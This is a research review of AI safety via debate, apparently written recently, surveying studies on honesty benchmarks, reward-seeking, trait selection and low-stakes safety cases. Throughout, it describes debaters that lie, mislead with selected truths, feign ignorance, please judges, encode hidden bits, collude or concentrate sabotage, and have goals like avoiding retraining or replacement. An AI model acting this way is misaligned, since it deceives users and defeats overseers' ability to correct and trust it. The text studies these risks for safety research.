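Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately. They asked language models about a fact neutrally, several times, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie about that fact, such as writing a press statement, and counted a lie if its statement contradicted its belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models are now old, but a developer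 could use the same method on a debater by comparing its answer in a debate with its answer to a neutral question.

Irving and colleagues switch between these meanings of honesty. Their theorem is about correct answers. They suggest instructing the judge to reward true and useful statements, and their hope for Nash equilibria concerns what the debaters try to do. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the "honest" debater was the one defending the true digit. The liar's only false statement was the name of the digit, and it otherwise misled the judge by choosing which true pixels to show.

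### A true answer with a false argument

In the debate about counting primes, a false argument loses even if the answer is right. There are six primes from 1 to 16, four in the first half and two in the second. Suppose Alice correctly says six, but claims that five are in the first half and one is in the second. Bob disputes the count for the first half, and the debate ends at a single number that she has described wrongly. To win, she needs a true count at every stage Bob might examine.

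This works because the judge rules against any argument in which Bob finds a flaw. When the judge rules only on the final answer, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice loses votes for a made-up step only if it makes the judge doubt her answer. Training on the correct answers has the same weakness, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a proof.

Which rule is better depends on what the user needs. If 90 of Alice's 100 answers are correct but 20 of those 90 have flawed arguments, a judge who punishes every flaw will reject 20 correct answers. That is a big loss for a user who only wants the answers, but it may be acceptable to a user who will rely on the arguments.

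An argument can also be honest even if it isn't how the debater reached the answer. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often rely on intuitions that they can't justify to a judge, so an honest debater may have to construct a different argument. For example, a surveyor who recognises a gutter leak at a glance might have to explain it with moisture readings. This is honest as long as she offers the readings as evidence and doesn't claim they are how she knew.

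### Telling the judge what the judge will accept

In the second row of the table, Alice gives a true answer that she doesn't believe. She might do this if she had learned to predict which answer the judge would accept. Suppose she and the judge each form a view on 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Alice's view | Judge's view | Questions | If Alice always gives the judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 87 | true answer, which she believes |
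| right | wrong | 8 | false answer, which she disbelieves |
| wrong | right | 3 | true answer, which she disbelieves |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | false answer, which she believes |

Alice gives 90 true answers this way and would give 95 if she were honest. An honest debater would give the same answers to 89 of the questions, so the developer can tell the two apart only by the other 11. If the developer takes the judge's verdicts as correct, the honest debater will look worse.

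This case can't arise under the assumptions of the 2018 theorem. Debaters with unlimited computing power can work out the answer to every question the theorem covers, so they have no reason to disbelieve a true one. The case can arise when debaters have limited computing power and can be mistaken.

In the third row, Alice gives the right answer but supports it with a falsehood that the judge will never give up. Bob knows that the gutter is causing the damp, but he can't win by saying so because the judge is certain that damp rises from the ground. The homeowner correctly keeps the wall, but then pays someone to waterproof the floor.

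Irving and colleagues discuss a worse version, in which the opening answer is a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may then depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing judges who are less prone to it, since tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias in earlier research. They also suggest changing the judges' instructions, since people have scored higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe.

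They expect optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. But Bob has a reason to correct the judge only if doing so helps him win. If the judge is ruling only on whether to rebuild the wall, and Alice could defend "no" just as well without mentioning groundwater, Bob would be wasting his turns by arguing about where damp comes from.

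Penalising Alice for saying things she doesn't believe might not help either. Evans and colleagues warn that if training rewards a falsehood and also punishes dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Alice would then sincerely blame groundwater, and a test like that of Ren and colleagues would detect no dishonesty.

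### Misleading with true statements

In the debates they ran between people, Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters make several claims that were each correct but together suggested something false. The honest debater couldn't dispute the suggestion, because the rules required choosing one claim to dispute. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. The honest debater could then choose that question as the point to dispute.

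The fix works when the false suggestion affects the answer under debate, but Holland and colleagues are concerned with suggestions that don't. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it in several ways. A debater who also wants people to blame poor maintenance can choose the evidence that suggests this. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about its maintenance that nobody has debated.

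Many strategies can win with a correct verdict, and a debater's choice among them can serve some other purpose. Suppose there are eight sound, equally convincing arguments that the bridge is unsafe. By choosing among them, Alice can convey three bits of information unrelated to the verdict. Over ten such debates, she can convey 30 bits. Bob may know what Alice is doing, but the rewards give him no reason to object, because her choice doesn't affect who wins.

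Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent lean in Alice's statements across many rounds, even if each statement is accurate enough by itself. In their model, a check over 100 rounds can detect a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a single-round check can detect, but it gives the judge more work. This limits one way of conveying extra information, and a debater might find others. The results also assume a debater with a second aim, and whether training would produce one is a separate question.

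The UK AI Security Institute had described a similar danger in *Unexploitable search* (2025). A model advising on research might always give sound advice but never mention problems the researchers have overlooked. One commenter objected that advice mentioning such a problem would beat advice that didn't, as long as people could recognise the problem once someone pointed it out. If so, Bob could win by pointing it out, and ordinary debate would discourage the omission. The danger would remain for problems people can't recognise even after a good explanation.

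### Pleading ignorance

In the holiday example, Alice could try to earn the reward that Irving and colleagues propose for justified ignorance by saying that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

If Alice is only pretending not to know, she loses if both debaters play optimally, because Bob gives the true answer and defends it successfully, which proves that the debaters could have settled the question. With weaker debaters, pretending can win more often than answering. Suppose Alice would win 70% of the time by saying that the wall doesn't need rebuilding. If she says instead that nobody can tell, Bob has to prove that somebody can, and he manages this only 20% of the time, so she wins 80% of the time by hiding what she knows.

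A developer would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless. Irving and colleagues point out that the opposite failure is harder to notice. A debater may answer confidently when it should admit ignorance, and its opponent may be unable to win by pointing this out.

Rewarding wins can encourage this sort of overconfidence. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true by the honest estimate, but a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

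They suggest scoring each debater on the probability it gave to the truth, using a rule that makes the honest estimate score best on average, such as the logarithm of that probability. Over 100 claims of this kind, the exaggerator typically gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true ones, or about 2 points in total, but loses 5.3 points on each of the two false ones. The game can remain zero-sum if each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's.

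Silence is harder to penalise. Evans and colleagues note that a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful and honest by their definitions, so developers must also aim for useful answers. Ren and colleagues recorded evasive answers separately from lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score.

### How far the other safeguards reach

The 2018 paper has three more safeguards that bear on these cases. The first is that nobody assigns a debater a lie to defend. Irving and colleagues chose this so that developers don't have to define what fooling the judge would mean and aren't explicitly training a model to deceive. This removes one reason to mislead, but two debaters who give the same true answer still compete to persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues hope the debaters will compete by finding subtle arguments rather than by "misleading salesmanship".

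Irving and colleagues also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the verdict then fails to answer the original question. How well this deters Alice depends on how often Bob exposes her. Suppose her honest case for leaving the wall alone wins 60% of the time. If she cites a made-up survey, she wins 70% of the time when Bob doesn't expose it and always loses when he does. Citing the survey then improves her chances only if Bob exposes it less than one time in seven.

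That requirement is fairly easy to meet, so this safeguard could prevent many invented facts. It could also help with misleading selections of true facts, if the judge understands why they are misleading. It doesn't help with the groundwater claim, because the judge won't accept the correction. It also can't reveal that Alice disbelieves her own true answer, since an honest debater could have made the same statements. Bob would need other evidence of what she believes, such as her activations.

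The last safeguard, using a new pair of debaters at each step, removes the reason to cover up an earlier lie but not the reason to tell one. Alice could still cite the made-up survey to win her own exchange, and new debaters would have just as much reason to agree with the judge about groundwater.

### When a correct answer is enough

Someone could reply that none of this matters, because the user sees only the opening answer. The homeowner never hears about the survey, the groundwater or the neighbour's pipes. If training has taught Alice to open with "no" when "no" is correct, her bad arguments have served their purpose and the user can ignore them.

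This is a good reply for questions with short answers. If Alice has to say yes or no and only one answer is correct, she can't slip in anything else without getting it wrong. Her beliefs don't matter either, as long as her answers stay correct on new questions.

The user must also be able to tolerate occasional errors, which is why Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument to low-stakes settings. One way to estimate the risk is to multiply the most a single decision could cost by the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. If a wrong answer costs at most £200 and the developer retrains the model after every 50 answers, errors can cost at most £10,000 between rounds.

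Buhl and colleagues assume that every error leads to the worst possible outcome. If a setting is safe even then, nobody has to know whether the model meant to cause harm. But they equate honesty with correct answers, so a true but misleading statement doesn't count towards the limit on errors. They acknowledge this gap for the research papers their proposed AI agent would write. They would use a paper only if it passed every debate on whether it contains untrue claims and whether it is informative, but true and subtly misleading claims might still get through. They also say that a model that advises researchers would need a separate safety argument, covering dangers such as persuasion and misleading advice.

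A correct opening answer is therefore not enough for long reports or open-ended advice, where the model chooses among many correct answers. It is also not enough if people read the debates to learn about a subject, since they would pick up any false or slanted arguments that had won.

Giving true answers may also not be enough when a model recommends a plan. Barnes and Christiano want models to "honestly tell us everything they know", including any consequences people wouldn't like. A model could correctly say that a plan will raise profits without mentioning that it will also poison a river.

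Evans and colleagues suggest that users could also ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would consider its previous answer misleading. If debate training produced correct answers to questions like this, users could get much of the benefit of honesty from correct answers alone. But the judge in training would have to recognize misleading answers. A judge who is certain that damp rises from the ground, for example, would see nothing misleading in an answer that blamed groundwater.

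## Does a trained debater want to win?

The argument from optimal play assumes that each debater is trying to win. Developers can't give a model that aim directly; they can only reward winning and see what the model learns. A model with an excellent record may have learned to pursue something else, or nothing in particular, so developers can't tell from its record what it will do when nobody is judging, or whether it will really oppose the other debater.

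### Reward and goals

Training strengthens whatever computation led to a winning statement. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this doesn't make a model pursue reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that collects trash. Training might leave it with a rule like "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, grab", which earns reward without referring to it.

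A learned rule can also differ from the one the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right. Running right had always led to the coin in training, so nobody could see the difference until the coin was placed somewhere else.

Evan Hubinger applied this worry to debate in a 2020 comparison of proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger treated the goals the debaters learn as a separate problem from whether the game rewards true answers, and paired debate with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. On either view, a proof that true answers win shows which answers training should strengthen, but not why the model gives them.

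### Three debaters who look alike

Suppose a museum asks whether one of its paintings is a forgery, and it is. Alice has won thousands of training debates by giving true answers to questions like this. At least three things could explain her record.

| What Alice has learned | Why she tells a judge that it is a forgery | What she tells the museum when no judge is watching |
|---|---|---|
| a habit of answering truthfully | this is how she answers questions | that it is a forgery |
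| a drive to please the judge | the judge would side with Bob if she said anything else | perhaps that it is a forgery, or perhaps whatever the director hopes to hear |
| another goal, such as staying in use | losing might lead the developer to retrain or replace her | whatever serves that goal |

The habit is the best outcome, though it could still fail on unfamiliar questions. If Alice had only ever debated paintings, she might be truthful about them but careless about contracts.

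The judge-pleaser is harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model has been tracking the approval of a grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and there is no grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. Alice might carry on as if a judge were present, which would do little harm if she imagined a good judge. She might also treat the museum's director as the new judge.

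A debater whose goal is something other than winning has a reason to debate well only while the verdicts affect that goal. In a 2020 online exchange about debate, one participant said that an AI that wanted anything at all might debate well to survive. If so, good debating is weak evidence about what a debater wants, because almost any goal would produce it.

To protect such a goal, a model has to consider how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this unprompted in some transcripts. It reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding how to act. It seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. This is therefore evidence that models can reason this way, but not that they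 hide bad goals.

The three outcomes can also blend. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several models similar to the judge-pleaser, including one that wants a high reward for the whole training episode and one that cares about the return on a single action. According to the essay, real models are unlikely to fit any of these descriptions neatly.

More training would not correct a judge-pleaser that correctly predicts the judge, because it earns at least as much as a truthful debater on every question. It would have worked for the program that ran to the right, since a developer could move the coin around so that running right and getting the coin earned different rewards. Kenton and colleagues showed that training can override an instruction to mislead, but an instruction is easier to remove than a goal that the model has learned.

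### Opposed rewards, compatible goals

Zero-sum rewards deter collusion between debaters who want to win. Donald Hobson argued in the 2020 exchange that these rewards may not deter collusion if each debater has learned to pursue a different proxy for winning.

In one of Hobson's examples, a judge presses a button if Alice wins and leaves it alone if Bob wins. During training, several things always happen together: a finger comes near the button, the button moves and a current flows. Alice might learn to want a finger on the button, while Bob learns to want no current.

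| What happens | Alice's goal: a finger on the button | Bob's goal: no current |
|---|---|---|
| the judge presses the button | achieved | not achieved |
| the judge leaves the button alone | not achieved | achieved |
| the judge cuts the wire, then presses the button | achieved | achieved |

Only the first two rows occur in training, and in those rows the debaters' goals conflict as completely as their rewards do. But once the debaters can persuade the judge to cut the wire, both do best by cooperating.

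Current debaters are unlikely to attempt anything so elaborate, but simpler goals learned in place of winning could have the same effect. Suppose Alice has learned to want the judge to accept her answer, and Bob has learned to want the judge's praise for his objections. Bob could satisfy them both by raising only a few clever but harmless objections, and the judge would never hear about a serious mistake in Alice's answer.

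Hobson thought debate could work even if the debaters pursued an imperfect stand-in for winning, as long as both pursued the same one. For example, if Bob wanted no finger on the button, cutting the wire would gain him nothing. Training one network to play both sides should make a shared stand-in more likely.

Hobson's other example shows that sharing a stand-in isn't always enough to make the debaters oppose each other. Each AI wants a high voltage in a wire inside its own circuits, and the judge has a switch that sends a one-volt pulse to one wire or the other. Although the two AIs want the same kind of thing, both could gain by persuading the judge to pull out the two wires and connect them to a high-voltage supply. Whether the debaters will oppose each other therefore depends on whether they can bring about an outcome that satisfies both, and a developer can't tell that from the rewards.

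Vojtěch Kovařík, whose defence of zero-sum rewards had started the exchange, agreed that this was a danger but thought it combined separate problems. He split the task of making debate work into three parts:

- **The debaters' goal.** Each debater's only ultimate goal is for the human to pick it, and it uses only words to bring this about.
- **The way they compete.** Debaters with that goal try to convince the human that their own answer is better. They don't jointly talk the human into rewarding both, and each can stop the other from brainwashing the human.
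- **What they convince people of.** Debaters who compete in this way persuade people only of things that are safe and useful.

Kovařík argued that every advanced AI raises the problem of giving it the right goal, whether or not it debates. He thought a developer could reasonably rely on the opposing debater for the other two parts, but that a developer who needed an opponent to keep a debater's goal in check had already made a mistake. Hobson had been more hopeful that an opponent could help. He suggested, for example, that if one AI tried to interfere with the outside world by sending out radio signals, the other might block them with noise.

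Kovařík's division shows where the argument from optimal play begins. It starts from the assumption that the debaters want to win the verdict, and covers only how they will compete and what they will say. Zero-sum rewards are a good way to set up that competition, but only for debaters who already have that goal. Kovařík suggested getting such debaters by confining the AI, by using a system too weak to do anything else, or by somehow ensuring that it doesn't want to do anything else. Hobson replied that a perfectly confined AI couldn't debate, because no human would hear it, and that a sufficiently weak one wouldn't be much use.

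### Does training teach models to follow the grader?

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure "reward-seeking", their term for how far a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is normally invisible because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts the same way as one that follows the developers.

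The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and users preferred different things. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. If each tended to write code the way it believed the grader liked, the model was following the grader.

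A model that read about the grader's preferences in its instructions might recognise a test, so the researchers taught the model about them by training it on documents instead. The documents described only what each party wanted, and not how AI models behave, because the model might otherwise imitate that behaviour. They had to cover two parties with opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that others would want the same thing.

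To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

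| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only those results would have thought it far more honest than the early version. But the 87% figure was close to how often the late version broke the promise before reading any of the documents.

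The same trend appeared in choices of coding style unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also increased the average shift towards the grader, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

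In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. It differs from the model in the original study in too many ways to say why the results differed.

The method also can't distinguish a debater that wants the judge's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both change their behaviour when the grader's preferences seem to change. A positive result would make a truthful habit a poor explanation of a model's behaviour, but either of these motives could still explain it.

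None of these models learned to debate, so the figures don't measure how often debaters follow their judges. Debaters may do so more often, because playing a debate well means predicting how the judge will rule, and training therefore directly rewards the knowledge needed to please the judge. But they may also do so less often, since Bob can expose at least some attempts to please the judge at the expense of the truth, while a coding model that games its tests has no opponent.

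The method should carry over more easily than the results. A developer could teach one copy of a trained debater that judges prefer cautious answers and users prefer confident ones, teach a second copy the reverse, and compare how they answer. Nobody would need to know the right answers, which is a great advantage for a method like debate. A debater that switched between caution and confidence to suit the judge might also switch between truth and falsehood, but the developer would have to test that separately.

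### What makes a tendency spread?

Two studies from late 2026 ask why training strengthens one tendency over another. In the simpler one, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how any trait of a model's outputs changes in a training step:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is how many times as likely the output is after the step as before it. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (It has a second term for traits that researchers measure inside the network, where the same output can score differently after a step.)

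Suppose a debater produces 10% of its answers by guessing what the judge believes, and these always win. The other 90% are truthful and win 95% of the time. If training changes the share of each kind in proportion to how often it wins, *ω* is about 1.047 for the guesses and 0.995 for the truthful answers. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.047 − 0.995), or about 0.005, so the share of guesses rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

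One such step has little effect, but the effects accumulate. The table below gives the number of steps needed, under the same assumption, for judge-pleasing answers to become as common as truthful ones.

| Truthful answers win, for every 100 wins by judge-pleasing ones | Steps if 1 answer in 100 is judge-pleasing at first | Steps if 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | never | never |
| 99 | about 460 | about 920 |
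| 95 | about 90 | about 180 |

Making judge-pleasing answers a hundred times rarer at the start only doubles the number of training steps. Reducing their advantage from five wins in 100 to one in 100 multiplies the number of steps by five. In this simple model, a developer would do better to improve the judge than to start with a debater that rarely gives such answers.

A perfect judge isn't enough either. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each problem came with a hint from the user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. In each of the 100 training steps, the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

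When the hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint on a separate set of 512 questions. The grader had never rewarded a wrong answer or agreement with the user. Following the hints had produced correct answers often enough that the habit grew along with accuracy. A debater could similarly learn to repeat the judge's opinions if those opinions are usually right and easier to work out than the answer, even if the judge never gives a wrong verdict.

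*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Each time the initial rate of reward-seeking drops tenfold, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by roughly the same factor.

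If a model trains on 50 kinds of task, a trick that works on one of them is reinforced only when that task comes up, while the strategy of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced on all 50.

Debate favours honesty more than this picture suggests, because answering truthfully also works on every kind of question if the judge is good. More varied questions should therefore weaken narrow tricks without necessarily favouring judge-pleasing over truth. Which of the two a debater learns would depend on how often the judge errs and on whether it is easier to predict the judge's decision or to answer the question. Nobody has yet measured this for a debater.

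### A safety case that leaves the goal open

In their 2025 safety case, Buhl and colleagues try to make a model safe enough to use without determining its goals. Their argument about an AI research agent rests on four claims.

1. **Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** Besides evidence that training hasn't stopped short of the best play, this needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can come close to equilibrium.
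2. **Debaters who play that well give correct answers nearly all the time.** Lacking the right answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impossibly expensive process, in which judges would consider every possible argument and counterargument. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process finds the truth.
3. **The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.**
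4. **The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.**

None of the claims mentions a goal. Buhl and colleagues use exploration guarantees instead of a test for scheming, which they consider too hard to define precisely.

The third claim depends on training continuing while the agent is in use. The developer submits every answer and action to debate, on questions such as whether an action is the right next step for the research, and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This removes much of the practical difference between the three debaters. If a debater's truthful habit starts to weaken, training can strengthen it again. A judge-pleaser never has to act without a judge. A debater with another goal can't simply wait for training to end, though it can still look for actions whose harm the judge won't recognise.

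The fourth claim is meant to limit the damage from such actions. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues restrict the work to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. They also assume that the agent isn't extremely superhuman.

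They give a rough formula for the total loss compared with a fully aligned agent. If *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* is the total number of decisions and *ε*′ is the error rate at equilibrium, the loss is at most on the order of

*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*.

The first term is the agent's loss while training adapts it to new situations, and the second is its loss from errors that training never removes. Increasing the number of decisions from 10,000 to a million multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. Over a long period, the errors the judge can't catch therefore matter most.

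A low error rate gives less protection if the agent can choose when to make its errors. Suppose it does 1,000 research runs of 1,000 actions each, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions in one run. Its 1,000 bad actions would sabotage no papers if they were spread evenly, one per run, but the agent could sabotage 200 papers by making five in each of 200 runs.

| How the 1,000 bad actions fall | Runs with enough bad actions for sabotage |
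|---|---|
| at random | about 4 |
| five at a time, in runs that the agent chooses | 200 |

Truthful debaters who make occasional mistakes would be closer to the first row, and a debater with a hidden goal could be closer to the second. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and reset the datacentre so that separate runs can't work together. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating. The copies could do this by following a simple rule, such as sabotaging only papers about how to monitor AI systems.

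The agent might also interfere with the arrangement, for example by switching off the continued training. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer may need separate evidence that it won't do this.

The approach fails when one action can do great harm, because retraining comes too late. A debater with a hidden goal could answer correctly in every debate until it had the chance to cause such harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, a developer would need a guarantee that the model isn't behaving well only to get through training, so the model's goals matter again. Buhl and colleagues hope that early advanced systems, working under careful restrictions, could do some of the research needed to determine those goals.
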